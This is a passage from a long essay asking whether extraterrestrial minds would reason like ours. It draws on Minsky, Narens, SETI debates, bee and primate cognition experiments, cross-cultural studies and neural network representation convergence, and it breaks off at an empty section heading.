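Minsky also had some experimental evidence. With his student Daniel Bobrow, he began to go through all possible Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a finite table of rules. Among the first few thousand, some stopped, many erased their input, and most soon began repeating the same steps forever. The few that did anything interesting all made a string of symbols one symbol longer, over and over again. Minsky regarded this as counting, and inferred that a growing mind would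 come across machines like these long before it found a different way to count.

The search covered very few of the possible machines. In one common format, with two symbols, there are 64 machines with one internal state, 20,736 with two and nearly 17 million with three. Minsky doesn't tally the different behaviours or say what made a machine interesting. The two people looking already knew how to count, which may have made them quick to notice counting. The order in which he met the machines also depended on Turing's way of writing rules. Müller looked for a neutral way to decide which computers are simple and failed to find one.

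The search still gives some reason to think that repeatedly adding one is an easy process for a brain to find. But a kitchen timer does that too, without any understanding of arithmetic. None of the machines Minsky describes could be said to have multiplied, let alone had a concept of number.

Minsky limits the argument further. He accepts that we may be unable to communicate with aliens who have evolved so far beyond us that we can't make sense of what they care about. His arguments may apply only to fairly early stages of mental evolution, when beings still care about survival, communication and control of the physical world. He hopes we could at least discuss with more advanced minds how they keep account of space and time. This limit matters a great deal for SETI, because Cocconi and Morrison, like many researchers after them, expected the senders to be much older than we are.

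### Calculating without the whole numbers

In *Surmising Cognitive Universals for Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, the psychologist Louis Narens complained that arguments for universal arithmetic tend to amount to "I can't imagine how it could be otherwise", and he set out to describe an alternative. He allows that a species with advanced technology must be able to add, multiply and compare particular whole numbers, but he doubts that it needs the idea of *all* the whole numbers, the series that starts 0, 1, 2, 3 and never ends.

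His example is the algebra of the real numbers, which are all the numbers on a continuous line, including fractions and numbers such as √2. The language of this algebra has symbols for 0, 1, addition, multiplication, "less than" and "equals". It also has "and", "or" and "not", and it can say that something holds for all real numbers or for some. We can write 2 in this language as 1 + 1 and 3 as 1 + 1 + 1, and prove that

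(1 + 1) × (1 + 1 + 1) = 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1

An engineer could use it to do any particular sum with whole numbers, but no formula in the language is true of all the whole numbers and nothing else.

Some simple formulas suggest why. The formula x × x = 1 + 1 picks out two points on the line, √2 and −√2. The formula "0 < x and x < 1" picks out an unbroken stretch. Any formula, however complicated, picks out only a finite number of points and stretches. The whole numbers are infinitely many separate points, so no formula can pick out exactly those points.

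Narens proves the same thing in a different way:

- Suppose that some formula N(x) did pick out the whole numbers. The language could then express ordinary arithmetic.
- Kurt Gödel and Raphael Robinson showed that if a language can express ordinary arithmetic, no consistent set of axioms that a machine could list will settle every statement in it.
- But Alfred Tarski and J. C. C. McKinsey showed that a simple set of axioms does settle every statement in the algebra of the real numbers.
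- So there is no such formula.

For this reason Narens doubts that prime numbers would serve as a common language. The aliens in Carl Sagan's novel *Contact* (1985) send their message in primes, as Simons recounts in *A Philosophy of First Contact*. A prime is a whole number above 1 that is not the product of two smaller whole numbers. Without the word "whole", no number would be prime, because every number above 1 is a product of two smaller numbers (7 is 2 × 3.5). Aliens who had only the algebra of the real numbers could check that 7 isn't 2 × 2, 2 × 3, or any other product of two smaller whole numbers, but they would have no general concept of a prime and no reason to make the check.

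Humans easily get from 1 + 1 + 1 to the idea of an endless series, because we notice that we can always write another "+ 1". Narens thinks this comes from our ability to reflect on the grammar of our own sentences, an ability that may have evolved because it helped adults learn foreign languages. We can't reflect in the same way on the rules our brains use for seeing, and an alien might be equally unaware of the rules it uses for calculating. A sense of small numbers, which even bees seem to have, wouldn't be enough to give it the idea of an endless series.

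The proof is sound, but it concerns a language, and a mind may have abilities that its algebra can't express. An alien that measured a wall by laying a rod end to end would be stepping through the whole numbers already. The example is also fragile. Suppose we add to the algebra a wave that repeats for ever. The whole numbers then come back, because they are the points from zero upwards at which

sin(πx) = 0

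Anyone who works with radio has to deal with repeating waves. An engineer could describe a single cycle, which isn't enough to define the whole numbers, but counting cycles is the obvious way to measure a frequency. Narens has shown that a technological species could lack the concept of a prime, but not that this is likely. He says he would be less suspicious if someone argued rigorously that evolution tends to produce such concepts.

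### Moving things without bending them

Narens has more confidence in geometry. He limits his claim to species that can signal between the stars and put objects into space, and he thinks they must be used to moving rigid parts. In 1868 the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz argued that if objects can move freely without changing shape, space must be equally curved everywhere. Only Euclid's flat space and a few curved ones fit that description, and some simple extra conditions rule out the curved ones. Euclid's geometry also saves work, because someone who knows the shape of a girder in one place can calculate where every part of it will be after a crane has moved it.

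Evolution may have supplied much of this geometry before there were any engineers. People can recognise a chair from a new angle, partly by mentally rotating it to compare it with a remembered shape. A grey patch on a white wall looks the same grey under a brighter lamp because the ratio of the patch's light to the wall's hasn't changed. In both cases the brain tracks something that stays constant while conditions change. Narens argues that this ability would help an animal survive on other planets too.

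Aliens without eyes could have Euclid's geometry in a form that doesn't rely on pictures. For example, they could define a sphere around a point f as all the places another point p can reach through rigid movements that leave f where it is. By a standard the mathematician Felix Klein proposed in 1872, two species have the same geometry if their rigid movements combine in the same way, whatever else they take as basic. Narens warns that even then, one species might be unable to express some of the other's concepts.

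Whiteson told Carroll about a more radical possibility, a physics without numbers. The philosopher Hartry Field worked out a version of Newton's theory of gravity that uses only relations, such as one distance being greater than another. Whiteson admits that it is neither beautiful nor very useful. Field's theory is good evidence that such a physics is possible, though calculating with numbers is quicker.

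### One world, one science

Scholars first read Egyptian hieroglyphs with the help of the Rosetta Stone, which carries the same decree in Egyptian and Greek. In 1975 Sagan wrote that "Science is the Greek of the interstellar Rosetta Stone". He reasoned that the laws of nature are the same everywhere, so anyone who investigates nature successfully will find the laws we have found. He concluded that we can use these shared laws to learn each other's languages. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher named this the "one world, one science" argument.

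Whiteson, in *Aliens might not have the same physics as us*, accepts the first part of Sagan's claim, that the same physical laws hold everywhere. Newton claimed that the laws governing a falling apple also govern the Moon, and the evidence has supported him. The second law of thermodynamics, which nineteenth-century scientists worked out with primitive engines and flasks of gas, holds even for black holes merging more than a billion light-years away. But Sagan also claimed that everybody must discover these laws, and some physicists are very sure of it. Whiteson quotes the string theorist Thomas van Riet, who says he doesn't even doubt that aliens will discover string theory, although no experiment has confirmed that it describes our universe.

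Rescher replied that science comes from an interaction between nature and the beings who study it, so it depends partly on their bodies, interests and culture. Whiteson imagines creatures in an ocean under the ice of one of Jupiter's moons, who might not know that a universe exists outside. Huygens assumed that creatures with reason would study the stars, but these creatures could not see them. Rescher also argued that natural science was not bound to develop even on Earth. He concluded that alien science may be as far beyond our reach as the science of the remote future.

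He is right that inhabitants of the same world need not ask the same questions. The comparison with the future is less convincing. Newton could not have predicted the theory of relativity, but he could probably have learned it from a patient teacher. An alien might be a worse teacher than a human physicist, but that alone wouldn't mean we could never understand its science.

Physics also limits how much observers' bodies can differ. A creature that could see neutrinos would have a very different picture of the Sun, but these particles hardly interact with matter, so Whiteson reckons the creature would need eyes the size of Jupiter. Carroll concludes that aliens will probably have to deal with electricity, magnetism and atoms, mostly as we do.

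Carroll also expects aliens to notice some of the same patterns. A planet contains about 10^50 atoms, but we can predict its path around a star knowing almost nothing about them except where their centre of mass is. Most other ways of summarising that many atoms would be useless for prediction. Whiteson objects that "planet" is a human category, because the solar system is full of lumps of every size and astronomers argue about where to draw the line. Carroll has the better argument, because the orbits don't depend on the category. Pluto's orbit didn't change when astronomers stopped calling it a planet, and aliens who classified the lumps differently would still find that the same equation predicted all their orbits.

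Even when two sciences describe the same orbits, their terms may differ in meaning. *Counting on Beauty* cites the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's view that "mass" means something different in Newton's physics than in Einstein's. Physics students learn both meanings, but from teachers who speak their language, and we might have no such teachers for an alien physics.

The philosopher André Kukla argued that Sagan's conclusion doesn't follow even if there is only one science. The universe has so many laws that two species could each know thousands of them without having any in common. The creatures under the ice might know all about currents and pressure, while a species on a dry planet knew about starlight and rock. Their beliefs wouldn't conflict, but they would have no shared topic on which to begin a conversation.

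Kukla considered whether fundamental laws, mathematics, radio or shared living conditions could supply a common topic, and decided that the problem was intractable. Fundamental laws would work only if both species had discovered them, and our physicists haven't yet reconciled quantum theory with gravity. Mathematics has infinitely many theorems to choose from. Simons points out that even if both sides began with prime numbers, they would still be a long way from everyday conversation.

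Kukla seems too pessimistic about radio. If we received a deliberate signal at 1,420 megahertz, we would know that the senders had some kind of antenna, as we do. A simple rod antenna works best when it is about half as long as the waves it sends, or about 10 centimetres at that frequency. Both sides could know this from practice, even if one of them had no idea why it was true, so they would have at least one subject in common.

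### A planet of blacksmiths

Aliens might have advanced technology without advanced science, though people often assume otherwise. *What If Aliens Don’t Actually Do Science?*, by Whiteson and Warner, points out that humans had impressive technology long before they had modern science. Egyptians built pyramids without our theory of materials. Smiths made swords that kept their edge, and brewers made beer, without knowing what was happening at the microscopic level. Scientific understanding speeds up progress and prevents some terrible mistakes, such as doctors going straight from corpses to delivering babies without washing their hands. But Whiteson and Warner think that science might not be strictly necessary even for travel between the stars. In an interview with Lee, *Aliens Might Not Do Physics Like We Do*, Whiteson likewise called a scientific mindset an accelerator but "not essential".

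In *Do aliens do physics?*, Whiteson (2026) adds that aliens might understand time and causality differently from us, and suggests we think of physics as a collection of useful frameworks instead of a single definitive description. If he is right, aliens could have good theories that look nothing like ours, and could also build good machines with no theory behind them.

In 1961 the astronomer Frank Drake proposed estimating the number of civilisations we might hear from by multiplying several factors together, such as the share of stars with planets. Whiteson and Warner add four more factors, which Johnston (2025), in *If you met an alien, what would you say to it?*, lists in his review of their book:

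- the chance that a civilisation has developed science
- the chance that we could communicate with it
- the chance that its scientific questions would mean something to us
- the chance that we would benefit from its answers

If each chance were one in two, and independent of the others, only one civilisation in sixteen would pass all four tests. Nobody knows the real figures, but Sagan's argument depends on the first three being high, and sharing one world and one set of laws doesn't guarantee any of them. Johnston suggests that alien visitors might come from a planet of blacksmiths.

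Whiteson gave Carroll an example of such visitors. They are like little bladders that float in a thick atmosphere by taking in gas and letting it out, so they have always moved easily in three dimensions. They learn to skip along the top of the atmosphere, then to protect themselves from space. Their star orbits a black hole, and after a million years of this they have an intuition for curved space that we lack. They then find a way to tear space and reach Earth, but they can't explain how it works.

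Carroll finds it hard to believe that anyone could get a rocket even to the Moon without some theory of gravity, though he can perhaps imagine someone building a computer by playing around with electricity. Whiteson's story also requires space to tear in a way that lets a traveller through, and nobody knows whether that is physically possible. Working without theory can also be extremely slow. Minsky estimated that evolution took a trillion bird-years to develop flight, while humans took only hundreds of person-years. A species with a million years to spare might accept that pace, provided that enough of its members survived its failures to learn from them.

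### What a transmitter requires

SETI researchers have a reply that avoids most of this problem. *Counting on Beauty* argues that we need to consider only aliens enough like us to build radio or laser transmitters, and that their thinking should match ours well enough for us to understand them.

Pasha (2025), in *A Philosophical Approach to CETI*, objects to expecting aliens to have human-like technology. He compares two collections of papers on communicating with aliens, published fifty years apart, and finds that most contributors to both make this assumption, generalising from one species. In the earlier collection, from 1974, Morrison admitted that no theory was strong enough to determine whether such a generalisation was valid. This is a good objection to the belief that aliens in general have radio. But anyone who sends us a radio signal has a transmitter, however rare transmitters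 may be, and the question is how much else we can infer about the sender.

We can't infer much from basic radio equipment. As Whiteson told Carroll, electrons moving back and forth are enough to make a radio wave, and some animals on Earth already produce and sense strong electrical signals. Humans first noticed radio by accident in 1879, when the inventor David Hughes walked along a London street with a telephone receiver and heard clicks from a spark-making device several hundred metres away. Experts from the Royal Society told him that it was ordinary electrical induction. Heinrich Hertz identified the waves a few years later while testing James Clerk Maxwell's mathematical theory of electricity and magnetism. Practice got ahead of theory again in 1901, when Guglielmo Marconi reported a signal from across the Atlantic. Many physicists had expected the waves to travel in straight lines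 and miss the other side. The following year, physicists suggested the correct explanation, a reflecting layer high in the atmosphere.

Signalling to another star is much harder. A signal that spreads out freely is about 7 × 10^20 times weaker after ten light-years than after the 3,500 kilometres of Marconi's experiment. Trial and error works for swords because a smith soon finds out when one breaks. Someone signalling a planet ten light-years away would wait at least twenty years to learn whether an attempt had worked, and if no reply came, they wouldn't know what they had done wrong. They would have to calculate in advance how much power to use and how narrow to make the beam.

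Sending a deliberate interstellar signal requires measurement, multiplication and a rule for how signals weaken with distance. All of these fit within the algebra that Narens describes, and an engineer could find the rule by taking readings at one, two and four kilometres, without knowing what a radio wave is. Such a signal would therefore be good evidence that the senders had quantitative rules like some of ours, but much weaker evidence that they explained those rules as we do, with electric and magnetic fields.

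We might also pick up a signal that nobody meant us to receive. Astronomers on Earth have used powerful radar to study asteroids, and most of each pulse carries on into space. Aliens could develop radar by trial and error, because the echo from a nearby asteroid comes back within seconds or minutes, so they could quickly see whether a change had helped.

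## Studies of animals and of human cultures

Minsky ran simple machines to find out which ideas a growing mind would encounter first, while biologists can study minds that have already evolved. If two lineages separately evolved the same way of drawing a conclusion, then either it is very useful or brains develop it easily. Both explanations might also hold on another planet.

Biologists call the separate evolution of similar traits *convergence*. Octopuses and people both have eyes with a lens and a retina, although their last common ancestor, which lived more than 500 million years ago, probably had little more than a patch of light-sensitive cells.

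Separate origins count for much more than the number of species. Suppose that all ten species in a survey can make some inference. If we begin by treating every possible rate of occurrence as equally likely, Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance that the next separate lineage will have it too:

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

Here n is the number of separate lineages examined and k is the number that have the inference. If all ten species evolved it separately, the chance is 11/12, or about 92 per cent. If they inherited it from one ancestor, they count as a single case and the chance is 2/3. If that ancestor was also ours, they add almost no evidence, because they belong to the case we started from.

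Nothing alive on Earth is completely separate from us, either. Octopuses and people inherited the same family of light-sensitive proteins, which their eyes use. Bees and people inherited nerve cells that work in much the same way, whereas an alien presumably inherited none of this.

### Accidents of history

In 1964 the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson argued that humanlike beings were unlikely to exist beyond Earth. Every species results from a long series of mutations, climates and extinctions, and a change at any step would have produced a different species. He saw no steady progression towards humans in the fossil record.

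The biologist Ernst Mayr made a similar case against Carl Sagan in the 1990s. Eyes evolved at least forty times on Earth, so they must be useful and fairly easy to evolve. But of perhaps 50 billion species that have ever lived, only one has built a civilisation that could send a radio signal.

Mayr's count is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first species on any planet to ask how often civilisations arise will find exactly one at home, however common they are elsewhere. He and Simpson were also mainly arguing about whether there is anybody to hear from. Someone who has received a signal already knows that a second technological species has evolved, and wants to know how much of the senders' reasoning resembles ours. Simpson's argument is still a reason for caution, since a species that reached technology by another route could have developed other habits of thought. But individual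 inferences may be common even if the combination needed for radio astronomy is very rare, and researchers can test individual inferences in animals.

### Bees, zero and adding one

A honeybee has about a million nerve cells and a human has about 85 billion. In *Numerical ordering of zero in honey bees*, Howard and colleagues (2018) showed bees two cards at a time, training some to fly to the card with more shapes and others to the card with fewer. The bees got sugar water for a right choice and bitter quinine for a wrong one. The researchers then removed the rewards and included a blank card. Bees trained to pick the lower number chose the blank over a single shape 63 per cent of the time, according to Science News' *Bees join an exclusive crew of animals*. Smithsonian Magazine reports that they did much better when the other card had four or five shapes, as expected if they placed the blank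 at the bottom of a scale.

The task in the next experiment was harder. In *Numerical cognition in honeybees enables addition and subtraction* (Howard, Avarguès-Weber and colleagues, 2019), 14 bees flew into a maze past a card showing one, two, four or five shapes, then chose between two more cards. If the shapes were blue, the correct card had one more shape than the first. If they were yellow, it had one fewer. After 100 rewarded choices, each bee took four unrewarded tests that began with three shapes, a number that had never appeared on the first card during training.

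| First card | Right answer | Wrong answer | Bees' correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 blue | 4 | 5 | 72.1% |
| 3 blue | 4 | 2 | 66.4% |
| 3 yellow | 2 | 1 | 63.6% |
| 3 yellow | 2 | 4 | 67.9% |

A bee that had learned only "more for blue, fewer for yellow" would have failed the first and third tests. The same team's companion paper, *Achieving arithmetic learning in honeybees and examining how individuals learn* (2019), explains that the wrong card in training sometimes repeated the number on the first card, so a bee that picked the most similar card would have got quinine. The bees learned at different rates, and the researchers found no consistent point at which bees suddenly grasped the rule. The bees still got about a third of the test answers wrong.

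### Counting shapes or comparing edges

Cards with more shapes usually differ in other ways too. If we cut a square into four smaller squares, the total area stays the same but the total edge length doubles. A bee could learn to choose the card with more edge without noticing the number of shapes.

In *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks* (2021), MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues trained 20 honeybees with the same kind of cards as in the zero experiment. On new shapes, the bees followed the number rule 71 per cent of the time. The researchers then offered cards that all had two shapes but differed in edge length and a few related features. Counting bees should have had no preference, but the bees favoured longer edges if they had learned "more" and shorter ones if they had learned "fewer". When they had to choose between three shapes with less edge and two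 shapes with more, they followed edge length rather than number about 63 per cent of the time.

MaBouDi and colleagues also simulated nine nerve cells that responded only to *spatial frequency*, roughly how often a picture alternates between light and dark. This network reproduced the results of the zero experiment. A blank card has no alternation, so it is at the bottom of that scale as well.

Zanon, Vallortigara and colleagues (2026), in *Stimuli that fit*, reply that the critics' analysis left out the low spatial frequencies on which bees' vision depends. They recalculated the cards' properties using the frequencies a bee can see, and concluded that the bees were responding to number. Five of the eight researchers had worked on the original experiments. One of them, Scarlett Howard, warns in Monash University's *Bees pass the maths test* against centring human senses when studying animals.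 Her warning is a good one. The reply seems to deal with the nine-cell network, but it is less clear whether it deals with the behavioural tests, in which edge length also varied.

Both sides may have described their own bees correctly. *A numerical bias in honeybees* (2026) reports training bees with number and size cues that agreed, then testing them with cues that conflicted. Most choices were based on number. But some bees ignored the other cues, while others switched between cues and chose against number when the two conflicted.

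Even a bee that does rely on number may not work it out as we would. In *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy*, Vasas and Chittka (2018) gave a simulated network of four nerve cells the visual input a bee receives as it flies along a card inspecting the shapes. The network could estimate how many shapes there were, largely because the bee's flight path presented them one at a time. A bee and a child could therefore give the same answer by quite different procedures.

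Some of the bee researchers drew a conclusion for SETI in the journal *Leonardo* and summarised it in Monash Lens' *Can we use bees as a model of intelligent alien life*. They propose the honeybee as a stand-in for an alien because its ancestors and ours diverged more than 600 million years ago. Since both species can do mathematics, they argue, it might form the basis of a universal language. They also say that a bee able to add or subtract one could in theory represent all the natural numbers.

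That last step goes far beyond the arithmetic experiment, which never used more than five shapes. Narens's engineers could add one as often as they liked and still lack the idea of a series that never ends. The bees needed a hundred training choices, rewarded with sugar or punished with quinine, before they could do the task, and humans chose the problem, the colours and the rewards. We could not train the recipient of a radio message this way. The experiment does support the more modest claim that a brain very unlike ours can learn to deal with small quantities.

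### Wasps that may rank colours

If Ann is taller than Beth and Beth is taller than Cath, then Ann is taller than Cath. Psychologists call this *transitive inference*. They test animals on it by teaching them which of two neighbouring items in a series is better, then offering two items that aren't neighbours.

In *Transitive inference in Polistes paper wasps*, Tibbetts, Agudelo and colleagues (2019) trained 40 wasps of two species on five colours, A to E. Each wasp learned one pair a day in a small box with a mildly electrified floor that was safe only near the right colour. A was safe when paired with B, B with C, C with D, and D with E. On the fifth day the researchers switched off the current and offered B and D together for the first time. Both species preferred B. Each of the two colours had been safe in one pairing and dangerous in the other, so a wasp that only added up its experiences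 should have had no preference.

Honeybees have brains about the same size as wasps' but fail at transitive inference. In *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength*, Giurfa, Lee and Macri (2025) trained 211 bees on five odours (A to E) in three experiments. The bees responded equally to B and D, and gave extra weight to their most recent experience. Tibbetts and colleagues suggest that wasps have more use for the inference because nest-founding queens compete for rank in a strict hierarchy, while worker bees don't. If they are right, aliens whose ancestors had to track who outranked whom would probably make this inference too.

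But the wasps may not have ranked anything. They could move freely, so a wasp that quickly learned to go to A would rarely have felt a shock at B. B would then have a better record than D. Giurfa and colleagues point out that free-flying bees in an earlier experiment built up this kind of uneven record, and that nobody measured it in the wasps.

Transitive inference is common among vertebrates. *Implicit Value Updating Explains Transitive Inference Performance* lists primates, rodents, birds and fish, and states that every vertebrate species tested so far had passed. In at least one later study, *In the absence of extensive initial training* (Bonin and Bshary, 2023), 19 cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, did not manage it without long practice. All these animals could have inherited the ability from an ancestor they share with us. The wasp result would therefore be much better evidence of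 convergence, but it is less secure.

### Which cup holds the food

In 2004 the psychologist Josep Call hid food in one of two cups and showed apes that one cup was empty. The apes chose the other cup. Parrots, some songbirds and dogs have since done the same. Their choice looks like the inference "A or B, not A, therefore B", but an animal could pass just by avoiding an empty cup.

A test with four cups makes that harder. The experimenter hides one treat under cup 1 or 2 and another under cup 3 or 4, then lifts cup 1 to show that it is empty. Cup 2 now certainly holds a treat, while cups 3 and 4 each have an even chance of holding one. An animal that only avoids the empty cup will choose cup 2 a third of the time. An animal may instead guess where both treats are and assume its guesses are correct. It will correct a guess that turns out wrong, but it can't tell the certain cup from a guessed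 one, so it will choose cup 2 half the time.

Children pass the cup task from about age three. Engelmann and colleagues (2022) found that 16 chimpanzees passed with two cups but not with three, where one cup was certain to hold a reward and the other two were not. *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task* (Jones and Call, 2025), which reviews this work, reports that with four cups they chose the certain one 48 per cent of the time. Baboons did a little better when they could search for themselves. After finding an empty cup, they tried its partner in 59 per cent of 463 trials, according to Big Think.

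The baboons had trouble with the other inference from "or", that if cup 1 holds the treat, cup 2 must be empty and the animal should move to the other pair. They chose at random. *Do Monkeys and Young Children Understand Exclusive “Or” Relations?* reports the same pattern in children between two and a half and four. Chimpanzees, however, moved to the other pair 85 per cent of the time, so what is hard for a child may be easier for a chimpanzee. Cherniak expected creatures to differ in this way, but the difference is smaller than it looks, because an animal choosing blindly among the three remaining cups would be right two times in three when cup 1 held the treat and only one time in three when it was empty.

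Jones and Call then tested 19 great apes of four species. As a group, the apes adjusted their second choice according to what the first cup had contained, but the six chimpanzees did not. The chimpanzees were much older on average than the other apes, and all the apes took the test in a communal area with other animals present, so the result may not apply to chimpanzees in general.

In an earlier, simpler test, reported in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* (2024), Jones and Call let chimpanzees choose one of two cups and then showed them what was under the *other* one. The chimpanzees could keep their cup or swap it for a visible piece of food half the size of the hidden piece. They swapped more often when the other cup had held the food. A rule of avoiding empty cups cannot explain this, because they had not seen inside the cup they gave up. They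 seem to have understood that the contents of one cup depended on the contents of the other, at least when there were only two cups.

The best evidence of convergence on this inference comes from a grey parrot called Griffin, whose lineage split from ours about 300 million years ago. In *Logical reasoning by a Grey parrot*, Pepperberg and colleagues (2019) gave him the three-cup and four-cup tests, and he passed both. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* describes two experimenters sitting opposite him and showing him each piece of nut before hiding it behind a screen. But Griffin is one bird, and he had spent years learning English words from people.

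### A picture of an apple

An animal can find food by exclusion without keeping track of why it believes the food is there. Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, tested whether chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda keep track of their reasons. They hid food in one of two places, gave a chimpanzee a clue, let it choose, gave it a clue that favoured the other place, and let it choose again. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026) reports that in the first two of these experiments, 15 chimpanzees changed their minds more often when the second clue was the stronger one.

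A later, more revealing experiment tested 22 chimpanzees. A chimpanzee saw what looked like food through blurry glass and chose that place. The experimenter then took out a screen, which had a picture of an apple stuck to it in some trials and was transparent in others. In a version with sound, a chimpanzee chose a box because something rattled inside, and the experimenter then took out either a stone or a leaf.

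Neither the picture nor the stone gave direct evidence about the other place, yet the chimpanzees switched to it significantly more often after either one than after the clear screen or the leaf. The leaf is an important control because it disappoints a hungry chimpanzee as much as a stone does, but it can't rattle, so the original reason for choosing the box still held. The easiest explanation is that the chimpanzees remembered choosing the box because it rattled and saw that the stone explained the rattle.

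In Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, Christopher Krupenye, a researcher outside the team, said he had no firm view on what form these thoughts take. Chimpanzees may think mainly in pictures. If so, they would be rational beings without sentence-like representations, which Evnine found hard to imagine.

This kind of care about evidence isn't universal even among animals that people know well. *Nonverbal Rationality?* reports that dogs, pigs and two-year-old children responded to unreliability, but not selectively. The chimpanzee results are the clearest sign that another species shares one of our standards, that a belief should be given up when the evidence for it is lost. But chimpanzees are among our closest relatives. Our common ancestor lived only about seven million years ago and may well have had the same standard, so the result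 adds very little to the case that we would find it on another planet.

### Too much credit and too little

Almost all of these results have a rival explanation that credits the animal with less intelligence. Morgan's canon, which the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed in 1894, favours that explanation. The standard cautionary example is Clever Hans, a horse who appeared to do sums in the early 1900s by tapping out the answers with a hoof. According to *The Social Relevance of Numbers*, most scientists at first believed he could do sums. Hans was watching his examiner, who unknowingly gave a sign when the horse reached the right number.

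The canon helps researchers avoid crediting a horse with arithmetic when it is only observant. But somebody can nearly always think of a lower explanation, even for human behavior. MaBouDi and colleagues mention an experiment in which adult humans learned to compare dot displays. Irrelevant features such as size explained half of the variation in their answers. A researcher who applied the canon to those answers alone might conclude that the adults couldn't count.

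De Waal calls this second mistake anthropodenial. His remedy is to expect similar minds behind similar behaviour in related species. That is reasonable for Georgia and her mouthful of water, but it would have been badly wrong for Hans, and it gives no guidance about bees, which are so distantly related to us, let alone about aliens.

At best, either principle helps researchers choose which explanation of an animal's behaviour to try first, but it cannot establish which one is correct. Researchers learned more about chimpanzees from the stone and the leaf, because the two explanations predicted different behaviour. They would need a similar test for an alien, and they could not set one up with a one-way signal.

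### Arithmetic and geometry without school

Differences between human cultures can show which parts of our reasoning come from school, but not what a different kind of brain would do, because humans are all one species.

The Munduruku of the Brazilian Amazon have no words for exact numbers above about five. Pierre Pica, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues showed them dots going into a can and some coming out again, and asked how many were left. As Howard and colleagues note, speakers of the language could do exact arithmetic with small numbers but could only approximate with larger ones. They could judge whether two groups of dots together outnumbered a third about as well as French adults could. Both groups had the same sense of quantity, but the French had also learned to count, which allowed them to work with large numbers exactly.

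Ferrigno (2020) found a preference that people share with monkeys. Monkeys, young children, American adults and adults from the Tsimane', another Amazonian people, sorted sets of dots, which they could do by number or by surface area. All four groups tended to sort by number.

Huygens would have been more interested in studies of geometry. In 2006 Dehaene and colleagues showed Munduruku villagers sets of six pictures and asked them to point to the odd one out, such as a pair of crossing lines among pairs of parallels. The villagers chose correctly about two thirds of the time, compared with one in six expected from guessing. American children scored about the same, and American adults did better. In a later study, villagers answered questions about perfectly straight paths that never end, which nobody has ever seen. Their answers about a flat world mostly agreed with Euclidean geometry.

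So people don't need school to understand some Euclidean geometry. They may get it from the kind of brain all humans have, or from moving solid objects around, as everybody does. Only the second explanation would lead us to expect an alien engineer to understand it too. We can't choose between the explanations by studying the Munduruku, because they have human brains and also move solid objects around.

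### White bears

In the early 1930s the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed villagers in Central Asia, many of whom had never been to school. He told them that in the Far North, where there is snow, all bears are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the Far North. He then asked what colour the bears there were. One man replied that he had seen a black bear and never any others, and that each place had its own animals. Others said Luria should ask someone who had been there. Villagers with even a little schooling usually answered "white" straight away.

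Luria concluded that schooling and collective work had changed how people reasoned. But the unschooled villagers' refusals to answer contain valid arguments, so they do not show that the villagers could not draw a conclusion from premises. If a person should speak only about what he has seen, and he has never seen Novaya Zemlya, then he should not say what colour its bears are. The villagers took Luria to be asking what they knew about bears, while he wanted to know what followed from his two sentences.

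The psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole found the same thing in Liberia. A Kpelle farmer was told that all Kpelle men are rice farmers and that Mr Smith is not a rice farmer. He declined to say whether Mr Smith was a Kpelle man, because he had never met him. When Scribner sorted answers by the reasons people gave, she found that those who reasoned from the premises were nearly always right, whether or not they had been to school. Schooling mostly affected how often people were willing to reason this way. Scribner and Cole could separate the effects of schooling and literacy because another Liberian people, the Vai, have their own script, which they learn outside school. Learning to read it did not have the effect that schooling had.

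If unschooled adults can already reason from unfamiliar premises, presenting the problem differently should be enough to show it. In 2005 Maria Dias, Antonio Roazzi and Paul Harris tested this with Brazilian adults who had little or no schooling. The adults reasoned from unfamiliar premises more often when the experimenter presented the premises as facts about a distant planet, which nobody could expect the adults to know first-hand.

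Scribner's interpretation fits the evidence better than Luria's, and it also matters for the animal experiments. Luria's villagers could explain why they wouldn't answer, but a chimpanzee can't explain why it ignores the certain cup. It may be unable to draw the inference, or it may have drawn it and not mind gambling when the experimenter will soon bring more food.

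## What artificial neural networks show about convergence

An artificial neural network is easier to examine than a chimpanzee's mind. It is a program made of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Researchers can record every number it computes, delete some of its units, or train a second copy on different data and compare the two. The most capable of these programs now prove mathematical conjectures that people had failed to settle for years, although they have no bodies and are built very differently from our brains. If networks that people built and trained in different ways all came to organise information about the world in similar ways, that would be some reason to expect an alien mind to do so too.

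### One reality behind the data

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks are already converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow and learn from more varied data. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. The shadows correspond to a network's data, such as photographs for a vision model and text for a language model. A photograph of a harbour and a description of it both depend on the same harbour, so networks that learn enough from either kind of data should come to represent the relationships between boats, cranes and gulls in the same way.

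Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that could do more tasks resembled one another more closely. They then gave pictures from Wikipedia to five vision models and the pictures' captions to 11 language models (Quanta Magazine, *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality*, 2026). The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its internal representations resembled those of the vision models, although it had learned only from text.

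Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. First, far fewer internal arrangements work for a thousand tasks than for one, so a network that can do many things has less room to differ. (Minsky's sparseness argument also relied on a shortage of good alternatives.) Second, a larger network is more likely to be able to reach the best arrangement, if there is one. Third, networks tend to settle on simple solutions. Networks with similar designs presumably share a measure of simplicity, but Müller found no neutral one, so the third cause may not extend to aliens. The first is more promising, since any creature that survives has to do many things. But Huh and colleagues accept that specialised systems, such as one that predicts protein shapes and one that keeps a car in its lane, might share very little.

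For example, they worked out which colours tend to appear near each other in photographs, and compared the result with language models that had learned how people use colour words. Both gave roughly the arrangement of colours that people perceive, even though the language models had processed only text. But both sources reflect human vision, because people wrote the text and cameras record red, green and blue light to suit human eyes. A bee, which sees ultraviolet but not red, would probably arrange the colours of flowers differently.

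### Comparing two networks

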